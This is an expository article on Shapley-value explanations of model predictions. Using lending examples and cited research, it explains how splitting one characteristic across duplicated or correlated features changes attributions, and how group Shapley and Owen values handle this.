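# When to group input features in an explanation of a model's prediction

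## Features, characteristics and how a prediction is divided among them

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a statistical model by dividing it among the model's inputs. Each input receives a share, positive or negative, and the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference, such as the average prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the shares, many of them based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its participants.

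A lender declines an applicant because a model predicted a probability of default that the lender judged too high. The model used five numbers: how many times the applicant paid 30 to 59 days late, how many times 60 to 89 days late, how many times 90 or more days late, the applicant's monthly income, and the share of the credit-card limit in use. An explanation for the applicant could list each late-payment count as a separate reason, with its own share of the result, or it could list late payment once.

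US lenders face this question in practice because they must give declined applicants specific reasons, at least on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, publishes sample notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The checklist there has a single line for "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", but separate lines for income too low for the requested amount and obligations too large for the income. Lenders may not just tick the nearest line. A lender that weighs bank references and other credit references as distinct factors should disclose them separately. The form doesn't specify whether three late-payment counts are distinct factors in that sense.

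### Several features, one characteristic

The five numbers in the file are features, each of which is one input column of a model. Payment history is a characteristic, a real-world property that one or more features describe. Credit analysts do not always use the words this way. A Federal Reserve report to Congress lists 312 "credit characteristics", but each is a single variable, or a feature in machine learning terms. Another Federal Reserve table assigns each of these variables to one of five broader groups (payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history, new credit and types of credit), which are closer to characteristics as defined here.

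A dataset can record one characteristic in several features for ordinary reasons. The applicant's late-payment counts follow the columns of Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers whose definitions appear in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026). Its compilers sorted late payments by severity, so one kind of event fills three columns. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives similar examples from car insurance, where insurers may count past accidents separately according to the damage and injury they caused, and from fraud detection, where a bank may count an account's transactions today, yesterday and so on. Repeated measurement can also spread one characteristic over several columns, as in a public dataset of credit-card clients that has six columns for repayment status, one for each month from April to September 2005.

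Ratios make features overlap in a less obvious way. The debt ratio in Give Me Some Credit is the borrower's monthly debt payments, alimony and living costs divided by monthly gross income. Income is also a separate column, so a change in income changes two features. Credit-card use is also a ratio. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) describes it as the balance on cards and personal credit lines divided by the sum of the credit limits. If a lender added the balance and the limit as columns, three features would depend on only two quantities.

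Sometimes the extra columns exist only because of how the data is encoded. Many models accept only numbers, so analysts replace a category with one yes-or-no column for each possible value. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical model with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker". An explanation may then attribute a patient's low risk of lung cancer both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker.

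Engineered variants are probably the largest source of related features in commercial models. The inputs in *Credit Scores* (2024) include the number of 90-day delinquencies in the last 6 months, the number in the last 36 months, the months since the most recent one, and the worst status on any credit account in the last 24 months. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, describe the general pattern of modellers building many features from a few base features or data sources.

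Features that describe the same characteristic are not always redundant. The two smoker columns are fully redundant because either can be computed from the other. The late-payment counts overlap much less. A borrower with four short delays and no long one has a different record from a borrower with a single 90-day delay, and that difference may be useful for prediction.

### The Shapley value

Dividing a prediction among features requires measuring what each feature added, and so defining what the prediction would be without it. The model alone cannot compute this, because it needs a value in every column to produce an output. A value function, written *v*(*S*), defines what counts as the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are known. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where the features correspond to players, a set of features to a coalition, and *v*(*S*) to what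 the coalition achieves.

A small invented model shows the calculation. Let *L* be the number of late payments and *U* the share of the card limit in use, and let the predicted risk of default, in per cent, be

$$f(L,U) = 5 + 5L + 5U + 5LU.$$

The applicant has two late payments and a card at its limit, so *L* = 2, *U* = 1 and the prediction is 30. The reference is a customer with no late payments and an unused card, for whom the model predicts 5. The difference to divide is 25 percentage points. If only the late payments are known, and card use stays at its reference value, the prediction is 15. If only card use is known, it is 10.

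A feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features become known. If the late payments come first, they add 10 points (from 5 to 15), and card use then adds 15. If card use comes first, it adds only 5, and the late payments then add 20. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which gives 15 points for late payments and 10 for card use. The orders differ because of the product term in the model, which is worth 10 points here and which the averaging splits equally between the two features.

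For *d* features, where *N* is the set of all of them, the credit of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what feature *i* adds to a coalition *S* that lacks it. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features, both fractions are 1/2. With three, the fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty (*i* comes first), 1/3 when *S* contains both other features (*i* comes last), and 1/6 for each of the two coalitions that contain one other feature.

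The formula is appealing because it satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the prediction minus the reference, as 15 and 10 add up to 25. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every coalition to receive the same credit. The null-player, or dummy, rule gives zero credit to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Linearity requires that if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the proof assumes a finite set of players and a number for each coalition.

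### Three ways to fill in an unknown feature

The calculation above used a baseline value function. Unknown features take their values from one fixed reference case *x*′, known features keep the applicant's values *x*, and the model runs on the mixture:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside *S*. The choice of reference matters a good deal. Measured from a customer who also has a full card but no late payments, the applicant's late payments receive all 20 points of the difference and card use receives none. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see a use for this in lending. A reference that agrees with the applicant on age, which nobody can change, keeps age out of the explanation and leaves the credit with things the applicant could act on.

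A marginal value function replaces the single reference with draws from the data. The unknown features take the values of one past customer after another, whatever the known features are, and *v*(*S*) is the average output:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Many authors call this version interventional. A conditional value function also averages over the data, but only over cases that agree with what is known:

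$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose the lender has ten past customers. Four had no late payments and an unused card, four had two late payments and a full card, one had two late payments and an unused card, and one had no late payments and a full card. If only the applicant's two late payments are known, the marginal calculation pairs them with the card use of all ten customers. Half of those cards were full, so the result is the average of 15 and 30, or 22.5. The conditional calculation uses only the five customers who had two late payments. Four of them had full cards, so the result is 27.

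| Value function | Nothing known | Late payments known | Card use known | Both known | Credit, late payments | Credit, card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Marginal | 16.5 | 22.5 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Conditional | 16.5 | 27 | 26 | 30 | 7.25 | 6.25 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. The marginal and conditional credits both divide 13.5 points because both start from the average prediction for the ten customers. The conditional credits are closer together because late payments and a full card are each partly a sign of the other. If the features were statistically independent, the marginal and conditional rows would be the same.

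Researchers disagree about which of them is preferable. Under a conditional value function, a feature can receive credit just because it is correlated with others. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, and the conditional method still gave the other seven non-zero credit. This does not violate the null-player rule, which applies to the value function rather than the model, because a feature that helps to predict other features does change *v*(*S*). This behaviour might suit someone looking for a stand-in for a forbidden variable, but it would not suit someone who wants to know which columns the model uses.

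Marginal and baseline value functions never credit a column that the model ignores, but they run the model on combinations of feature values that may not exist. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of an engineered feature that is the product of two others. Holding the two factors fixed while drawing the product from elsewhere makes the inputs contradict each other, and the model has learned nothing about such cases. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the conditional alternative requires estimating how every subset of features depends on the rest. Practice is divided, with Jullum and colleagues using the conditional version and Chen and colleagues the baseline one.

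### Integrated gradients

Where a model has a well-defined slope in each feature, as a neural network does and a collection of decision trees does not, there is a route that avoids coalitions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed to move along the straight line from the baseline to the case, changing all features at once, and to add up each feature's slope on the way:

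$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the lending example, a point a fraction *t* of the way from the reference to the input has 2*t* late payments and card use of *t*. The slope in *L* is 5 + 5*t*, which averages 7.5, so the change of two late payments gets a credit of 15. The slope in *U* is 5 + 10*t*, which averages 10, and card use changes by 1, so its credit is 10. These credits match the baseline Shapley values and again sum to the prediction minus the reference, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

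The methods agree on this simple model, but not on every model. For a function equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because the output equals that input along the entire straight line from the baseline. The baseline Shapley value gives each input half the credit, since neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer. They claim that their own method, integrated gradients, is more practical for large networks because 20 to 300 gradient evaluations suffice, while the Shapley value depends on an astronomical number of possible feature orders.

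### The list of players

All these calculations start from a list of players, the things that receive credit. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) includes the players, the total payout and the value function among the components an analyst must identify before applying the Shapley value to a model. Most software treats each column as one player, which makes the choice of players easy to overlook.

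For the declined applicant, one list has five players and 120 possible orders. Another has three players (late payments, income and card use) and six orders, with the three late-payment counts always becoming known together. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player rule can hold in both games. Symmetry requires equal credit for players who contribute equally, but it does not determine whether the late-payment counts are three players or one. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Dimensions of Power* that changing how features are combined into players changes the game, so scores from the two games are not directly comparable.

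A result of Sundararajan and Najmi shows that changing the list of players can change the credit each feature receives, even when the model, case, baseline and Shapley formula stay the same. Suppose a model outputs the cube of the sum of two features, whose values are 5 and 1, and the baseline is zero. The output is 216, and if each feature is one player, the baseline Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. If each feature's change is instead cut into many small equal steps, and every step is a player, a feature's credit is the sum of the credits of its steps. As the steps become finer, the two totals approach 180 and 36, which are exactly the integrated gradients.

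Lenders more often meet the same issue with correlated columns. Kumar and colleagues observe that the modeller must decide which features count as players and which are redundant. They note that two audits of effectively the same function can produce different credits if this choice differs, for example if an exact duplicate of a column counts as an additional player in only one of them.

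## How splitting one characteristic changes its credit

Exact duplicates are the simplest redundant columns, and their effect on Shapley credit is easy to calculate. A lender's dataset might have the same late-payment count in several columns because more than one source system supplied it. The extra columns add no information, so a model can make the same predictions without them. But if every column counts as a separate player, the duplicates can change the credit given to late payment and to other features.

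### Exact copies

An invented dataset describes two characteristics, with *k* identical columns for late payment (*C*) and one column for card use (*D*). Values are differences from the reference prediction, so knowing nothing is worth 0. Knowing only *C* is worth *a*, knowing only *D* is worth *b*, and knowing both is worth *c*. Knowing one copy of *C* is enough to know *C*, so further copies add nothing. This is true of a conditional value function because past customers who match the applicant on one copy match on all of them.

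A random order of the players contains *k* copies and *D*, and each of these *k* + 1 players is equally likely to come first. Some copy therefore precedes *D* with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). In that case the first copy adds *a* and the other copies add nothing, wherever they fall. With probability 1/(*k* + 1), *D* comes first and adds *b*. The next player must then be a copy, which adds *c* − *b*, and the rest again add nothing. On average the copies together receive

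$$\Phi_C(k) = \frac{k}{k+1}\,a + \frac{1}{k+1}\,(c-b) = \frac{ka + c - b}{k+1}.$$

By symmetry each copy gets a *k*-th of this total, and by efficiency *D* gets what remains of *c*.

Suppose late payments alone raise the predicted probability of default by 0.30, card use alone raises it by 0.20, and both together raise it by 0.35.

| Copies of *C* | Credit of each copy | Total for *C* | Credit of *D* |
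|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.2625 | 0.0875 |
| 4 | 0.0675 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

When late payment appears in one column, it has almost twice the credit of card use. With three copies of late payment, all columns have equal credit. With four, card use ranks first among individual columns, although the late payment columns together have more than three times its credit.

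Kumar and colleagues show that when one of two features gains an exact duplicate, the weight on the other feature's contribution when it comes first falls from a half to a third, and the weight on its contribution after the duplicated feature rises from a half to two thirds. Seiler, Mase and Owen (2021) found the same shift in *What makes you unique?*, which uses the Shapley value to measure how far each item of personal data narrows down who someone is. Their realistic example of near-duplicates is an email address and a mobile phone number in a file of transactions.

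### Smaller parts and a different total

Two things happen in the table. Each copy's credit shrinks because more columns share it, and the total for *C* drifts upwards. The drift is easier to see if the formula is in another form:

$$\Phi_C(k) = a - \frac{a+b-c}{k+1}.$$

As the number of copies grows, the total approaches *a*, the worth of *C* on its own, because it becomes nearly certain that some copy will precede *D*. The total rises if the characteristics are substitutes, worth less together than the sum of their separate values (*a* + *b* > *c*). It falls if they are complements, worth more together (*a* + *b* < *c*), and does not change if their values simply add.

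Late payment and card use are substitutes in the table, since their separate values of 0.30 and 0.20 add up to more than their joint value of 0.35. If the two were worth 0.10 and 0.05 alone but 0.25 together, late payment's total credit would fall from 0.15 with one record to 0.125 with three. If they were worth 0.30 and 0.20 alone and 0.50 together, late payment's total would stay at 0.30 for any number of records. But two records would then get 0.15 each and rank below card use at 0.20, so splitting a characteristic can lower its rank even when its total does not change.

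Correlation alone can make characteristics substitutes. In the example of the ten past customers, late payments and card use were complements under the baseline value function because of the model's product term. Under the conditional value function they are substitutes, worth 10.5 and 9.5 percentage points separately but only 13.5 together. Late payments get 7.25 points of credit and card use gets 6.25. Adding one duplicate of the late-payment column would raise the total credit for late payments to 8.33, but each copy would get only 4.17, so card use would rank first with 5.17. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly distinguishes redundant from synergistic interactions, and notes that the Shapley value divides either kind equally among the features involved.

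The rise for substitutes also occurs when there is more than one other feature. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied markets for data, where a seller might copy a dataset and pose as several sellers. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Then the total credit of a player and its copies never falls as copies are added, and it converges to the player's stand-alone value. In their three-player example, a player adds 3 when it joins first, 2 on average when second and 1 when last, so its Shapley value is 2. One copy raises the pair's total to 7/3, and each later copy adds less than the one before.

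*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with complements. The target is true when feature 1 is true and at least one of features 2 and 3 is true, and the value of a set of features is how much information it gives about the target. Feature 1 starts with a Shapley value of 0.65, against 0.15 for each of the others. After three duplications it has 0.15, while the others have 0.18 each and rank first. These figures are consistent with four copies in all, with a total of about 0.59, so most of feature 1's loss comes from dividing the credit among the copies and only a little from the lower total. The paper describes how this could affect a scientist who suspects a disease mechanism and therefore measures many proteins connected with it. The more such proteins the scientist measures, the less important each will look.

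Duplicating a column can also raise its credit when the explanation is of a single prediction. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding a clone never raises the original's score, and in its simplest case the score falls from 1 to 1/2. But its value function measures how strongly the target depends on a set of features, which cannot decrease when a feature is added. A single prediction can decrease. Suppose late payments alone raise the predicted risk by 0.10, card use alone raises it by 0.20, and both together raise it by only 0.08. A single late-payment column then gets −0.01, while two copies get about +0.013 each. For the same person and the same predictions, the explanation would count late payment in the applicant's favour with one column and against the applicant with two.

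Changing the formula helps only in part. Han and colleagues show that the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, leaves the total credit unchanged after the first duplicate but reduces it towards zero as more are added. In the table's example, the totals for one to four records of late payment would be 0.225, 0.225, 0.169 and 0.1125. Catav and colleagues instead score a feature by its largest contribution to any coalition. Each late payment record then keeps 0.30 and card use keeps 0.20 however many duplicates there are, but the scores no longer add up to the 0.35 to be explained. They sum to 0.50 with one late payment record and 1.40 with four. No method can avoid this choice, because the credits cannot add up to a fixed total if every copy keeps the credit of the original.

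Researchers disagree about whether adding a redundant feature should change the importance of the others. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) adopts as an axiom that it should not. Pries and colleagues consider a decline natural, arguing that information loses value once it is common knowledge. A decline may be reasonable for a dataset as a whole, but it is harder to accept in an explanation of one person's score, where the extra columns add no information about the person.

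### Copies under a marginal value function

The derivation assumes that knowing one copy's value gives the values of the others. A marginal value function fills in missing copies without using the known ones, so the model may receive two different values for the same count.

For a linear model the result is simple. If feature *j* has weight *β<sub>j</sub>* and average *μ<sub>j</sub>*, its marginal credit is

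$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j).$$

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) derives this formula for independent features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives it for the marginal value function, which doesn't require independence. Copies all deviate from the average by the same amount, so their total credit is the sum of their weights times that deviation. As long as the sum of the weights stays the same, splitting changes neither the total credit for late payment nor the credit for card use.

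The copies share the credit according to their fitted weights. Suppose the applicant has five more late payments than average and the copies' weights sum to 0.06, so their total credit is 0.30. Weights of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 give credits of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Weights of 0.06, 0 and 0 give all the credit to one copy and none to the two that the model ignores. Weights of 0.10, −0.04 and 0 would make one copy appear to raise the risk by 0.50 and another appear to lower it by 0.20. All three models make identical predictions for every real customer, so the data cannot determine which weights are right.

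The training method determines how credit is divided among correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues compare the lasso, a form of regression that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, with the elastic net, which tends to spread weight across the group. A lender that switched from one to the other could change which late-payment column appears in its explanations without changing its decisions much. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, who worked at the card issuer Discover, raise the same concern about models that a company retrains periodically in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021). Different models can fit the same data about equally well and still have very different marginal explanations.

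A conditional value function gives exact copies equal credit whatever their weights, even if the model doesn't use some of them, as with the seven unused features in the diabetes model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues also found that, for a linear model of mortality that left out body mass index, adding the index to the list of players lowered the relative importance of the features that the model did use. Their labels for the two kinds of credit, "true to the model" and "true to the data", are still in use, for example in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

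Both ideals are difficult to satisfy at once. One axiom in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) is that an explanation must not systematically favour one of two perfectly redundant features. When a model uses only one copy, marginal credit violates this axiom, while equal credit violates the rule that an unused column gets nothing. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives a proof of the conflict. It considers two duplicate features that fully determine the target, and two models that each use only one of them. If an unused feature must score zero in each model, and scores for models must be consistent with scores for the data, then the only possible value function is zero everywhere.

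In a nonlinear model, splitting can also change the total under a marginal or baseline value function, and not necessarily in the same direction as before. For example, suppose a rule flags an applicant only if a late-payment indicator and a full-card indicator both equal 1, with a baseline of 0 for each. Each indicator gets half the credit. If the rule is rewritten to require two copies of the late-payment indicator as well as the full-card indicator, it flags the same real applicants, but all three columns are now necessary and get a third each, so late payment's total rises to 2/3. If the value function had instead treated knowing one copy as knowing both, the formula for exact copies would have given a total of 1/3.

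The method of drawing missing values also affects the credits. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two binary features that always agree and are both 1 in half the cases. The credits for an input of ones add up to 0.5 if both missing values come from the same past case. If they come from separate cases, the average prediction drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so the credits add up to 0.75.

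The difference between value functions is easy to overlook in practice. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) scores a candidate dataset by the average Shapley credit of its features, relative to the highest credit of any feature in the model. It assumes that a feature duplicating existing information gets almost no credit, which can be true under a marginal value function if training happens to ignore the duplicate, but is false under a conditional one. In the table, the two copies of late payment get 0.125 each under a conditional value function, the highest credit of any column, so a feature that added nothing would get the top score of 1. The framework uses the score only for diagnosis, which limits the harm. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes the general point with two identical AI models as the players. Each gets half the credit, although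 removing either one would lose nothing.

### Imperfect copies

The three late-payment counts in a credit file overlap only in part, so they do not split the credit equally, and their total includes whatever each contributes beyond the others. But much of the division remains as long as they share most of their information. Han and colleagues bound the extra credit for slightly altered copies that contribute as much as exact ones when no other copy is present. If each adds at most 0.01 once another copy is known, the total for three of them exceeds that for exact copies by at most 0.03. In the lending example, late payment would receive at most 0.2925 in total, or less than 0.10 per column on average.

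Research on random forests, which combine many decision trees, shows that the problem also occurs with measures other than the Shapley value. These measures score a feature's importance for a whole model, not for one prediction. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) analyses permutation importance, the increase in a model's error after one column is shuffled. When several columns are correlated, the importance of each falls towards zero as the correlation grows, and it falls faster when there are more of them. Independent features can then rank higher even if they are less informative.

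Permutation importances do not have to add up to a fixed total, so their sum can also shrink. In simulations with correlated features, *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data* (2014) found that the sum of the individual importances fell as the group grew. Shuffling one column does little harm to the predictions when correlated columns still carry the same information. The importance of the group as a whole rose because the larger group contained more information.

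Another common measure credits each feature with the information gained at the points where the trees use it. These credits add up to a fixed total, as Shapley values do. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) shows that adding a fully redundant copy of a feature does not simply halve the original's score, and that it also changes the scores of non-redundant features. Adding more copies amplifies both effects.

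### Short lists of reasons

A careful reader could reassemble a split characteristic from a full list of credits, but not from a list of the top few reasons. Lenders often give applicants this shorter list, which is chosen entirely by rank.

Suppose the values add, so that splitting a characteristic into several columns leaves its total unchanged. Late payment is worth 0.24, card use 0.10, income 0.07 and recent credit applications 0.05, and the lender reports the top three reasons. If late payment occupies one column, the list is late payment, card use and income. If it occupies two equal columns of 0.12, they take the first two places, card use comes third and income drops out. If it occupies six equal columns of 0.04, late payment drops out of the list, although its total of 0.24 exceeds the combined 0.22 of the three reported reasons.

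Which failure occurs depends on the size of the characteristic relative to the number of columns. A dominant characteristic with a few variants fills the list, while one with many variants falls below its competitors. *Random Forests* (2008) added highly correlated variants of two features to a simulated dataset and ranked the result by importance. With ten variants of each, one feature and its variants took four of the first five places. The other feature fell from third among the original six to sixth in the expanded set. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe the opposite outcome for models with many dependent features, where informative features sink to the bottom of the ranking and less useful independent ones rise. Jullum and colleagues likewise observe that dependence can split one joint contribution into many small Shapley values.

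Deleting repeated reasons from the finished list would solve only part of the problem. It would make room for income in the two-column example, but it could not restore late payment in the six-column example, because no late-payment column made the list.

### What the credit of a single column means

In all of these results, the Shapley value correctly measures the contribution of a single column. With a marginal value function, it measures how much the column's value moved the model's output. With a conditional one, it measures how much learning the column's value changed the expected prediction, averaged over what might already be known. A low value for the fourth copy of a late-payment count is correct, since anyone who has seen the other three learns nothing from it, but it should not be read as the weight of payment history.

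Several authors defend credit for single columns on similar grounds. *MinShap* (2026) separates attribution from redundancy, because a feature can contribute substantially to a prediction even when other features contain the same information. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that a practitioner may want a largely redundant feature to receive less importance. Catav and colleagues, although they criticize the Shapley value, distinguish between explaining a phenomenon and explaining a model. To a scientist, correlated genes are equally important signs of a disease, but an engineer checking a model wants to know which of those genes the model uses, and a joint figure would hide that.

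Chen, Janizek and colleagues apply this argument to loans. They trained a model to predict default on data from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional credit. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another in the order of the ranking. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster, which they take as evidence that it is more useful to a declined applicant. The experiment shows that marginal credit identifies the features that drive a model's predictions. It is weaker evidence about what applicants can use, because it changes features one at a time, and an applicant can't improve one late-payment count while an exact copy of it stays the same.

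The defence also works less well for features that were never split. In the lending example, card use falls from 0.125 to 0.0875 when late payment goes from one column to three, even though the applicant's card use and the model's predictions haven't changed. Adding the three late-payment credits together would put late payment back in first place, but the sum would be 0.2625 instead of the original 0.225, and card use would still have 0.0875.

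## Three ways to give credit to a group

An analyst can credit late payment as a whole by adding up the credits of the late-payment columns. The analyst can also treat the columns as a single player from the start, then divide that player's credit among them if the explanation needs the detail. These calculations can give different totals for the same model, applicant and value function.

### One game, three calculations

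Suppose the lender's model has three inputs: the number of payments 30 to 59 days late (*A*), the number 90 or more days late (*B*), and card use (*D*). As in the example with exact copies, knowing *A* and *B* together raises the predicted risk by 30 percentage points, knowing *D* alone raises it by 20, and knowing all three raises it by 35. But *A* and *B* now overlap only partly, so knowing *A* alone raises the prediction by 20 points and knowing *B* alone raises it by 26. Knowing *A* and *D* raises it by 29, and knowing *B* and *D* raises it by 33.

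The table shows what each feature adds in each of the six possible orders.

| Order | *A* adds | *B* adds | *D* adds | *A* and *B* in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B*, *D* | 20 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| *B*, *A*, *D* | 4 | 26 | 5 | 30 |
| *D*, *A*, *B* | 9 | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| *D*, *B*, *A* | 2 | 13 | 20 | 15 |
| *A*, *D*, *B* | 20 | 6 | 9 | 26 |
| *B*, *D*, *A* | 2 | 26 | 7 | 28 |
| Average, all six orders | 9.5 | 14.5 | 11 | 24 |
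| Average, orders that keep *A* and *B* together | 8.75 | 13.75 | 12.5 | 22.5 |

The summed attribution of a group *G* is the total of its features' ordinary Shapley values:

$$\phi^{\text{sum}}_G = \sum_{i \in G} \phi_i.$$

Ordinary Shapley values average over all six orders, so late payment gets 9.5 + 14.5 = 24 points and card use gets 11.

The group Shapley value applies the Shapley formula to groups instead of features. If the grouping $\mathcal{G}$ has *m* groups, the credit of group *G* is

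$$\phi_G = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T \cup G) - v(Q_T)\bigr],$$

where *T* is a set of other groups, |*T*| is the number of groups in it, and *Q<sub>T</sub>* contains all their features. With *A* and *B* in one group and *D* in another, there are only two orders. Late payment adds 30 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after card use, so its credit is 22.5. Card use gets 12.5.

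The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives each feature its own credit but respects the grouping. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, defines it as an average over the orders that keep every group together. Four of the six orders qualify, and they give 8.75 points to *A*, 13.75 to *B* and 12.5 to *D*. The general formula for a feature *i* in group *G* is

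$$\omega_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G\}} \;\sum_{K \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\;\frac{|K|!\,(|G|-|K|-1)!}{|G|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_T \cup K)\bigr].$$

*K* is a set of other features from *i*'s group. One fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in *T* come before *G*, and the other is the probability that exactly the features in *K* come before *i* within *G*.

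The Owen values of *A* and *B* add up to 22.5, the group Shapley value. This holds for every game, and *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide, 2024) calls it the quotient game property. Owen's original procedure, which the paper sets out in formulas, shows why it holds. The procedure first treats each group as a single player, and late payment gets 22.5 points. It then works out what each part of the group would get if only that part represented late payment. *A* would get the average of 20 and 9, or 14.5, and *B* the average of 26 and 13, or 19.5. These numbers define a smaller game within the group, where *A* adds 14.5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 8.75. The Owen values are the Shapley values of this smaller game, and because the Shapley value is efficient, they add up to what the whole group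 got.

Ordinary Shapley values lack this property because they include the two orders in which card use comes between the late-payment counts. Card use adds 20 points when it comes first and 5 when it comes last, an average of 12.5. When it comes between the counts, it adds only 9 or 7, because either count alone contains much of the information about late payment. Including those orders lowers card use's credit from 12.5 to 11 and moves the other 1.5 points to late payment.

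The group's credit could be divided in other ways that add up to the same total, such as an equal split of 11.25 points each for *A* and *B*. Gonçalves-Dosantos and Alonso-Meijide cite a 1997 proof that, among methods that reduce to the Shapley value when every group has one member, only the Owen value has both the quotient game property and balanced contributions. Balanced contributions means that *A*'s credit changes by the same amount when *B* leaves the group as *B*'s credit does when *A* leaves. In the example, if either left, all three players would be separate and would receive their ordinary Shapley values. *A* would go from 8.75 to 9.5 and *B* from 13.75 to 14.5, a gain of 0.75 for each.

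Summing and grouping can give credit of opposite signs. In the earlier example, where duplicating the late-payment column turned its credit from negative to positive, the summed attribution for the two columns is about +0.027. The group Shapley value is −0.01, exactly what a single column would get. Adding more copies to the group cannot change the group value, which matters for arguments that start from different ways of recording the same facts.

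The group Shapley value also depends less on how the value function treats unusual combinations. Under the earlier rule, which required both copies of a late-payment indicator and a full card, the two copies' total credit was 1/3 if knowing one copy counted as knowing both, and 2/3 if it did not. The group Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, because no coalition it uses contains one copy without the other. The Owen value does use coalitions with only one copy when it divides credit within the group, so it does not avoid contradictory inputs.

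The group Shapley value of late payment would be the same for any values of *A* and *B* alone, so nobody can recover the features' credits from it. The ordinary credits don't determine the group's credit either. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas write in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley* that they know of no general conversion in either direction.

### When the sum and the group value agree

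Jullum and colleagues proved in 2021 that the summed attribution and the group Shapley value are equal under two conditions. The model must be additive across groups, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group:

$$f(x) = \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} f_G(x_G).$$

The groups must also be statistically independent of each other. Features may interact and depend on each other within a group. The theorem concerns the conditional value function, and under its conditions both credits equal

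$$f_G(x_G) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_G(X_G)\bigr],$$

the group's own part of the prediction minus the average of that part.

The result holds because under these conditions the groups cannot affect each other's contributions. Additivity splits the expected prediction into one part per group, and independence means that learning one group's values does not change the expected parts of the others. A whole group therefore adds the same amount whenever it becomes known, so its average over all orders is also that amount. A single feature's contribution depends only on which members of its own group came before it. The features of each group therefore form a separate game, and by efficiency their credits add up to the amount the whole group adds. Since only the order within the group matters, each feature's Owen value also equals its ordinary Shapley value.

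With a marginal or baseline value function, additivity alone is enough for the credits of single features to sum to the group's credit, because those functions fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones. A lender who explains an additive scorecard this way can therefore add up the credits of single columns. The conditional value function requires more than additivity, and Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that their two conditions rarely hold in practice.

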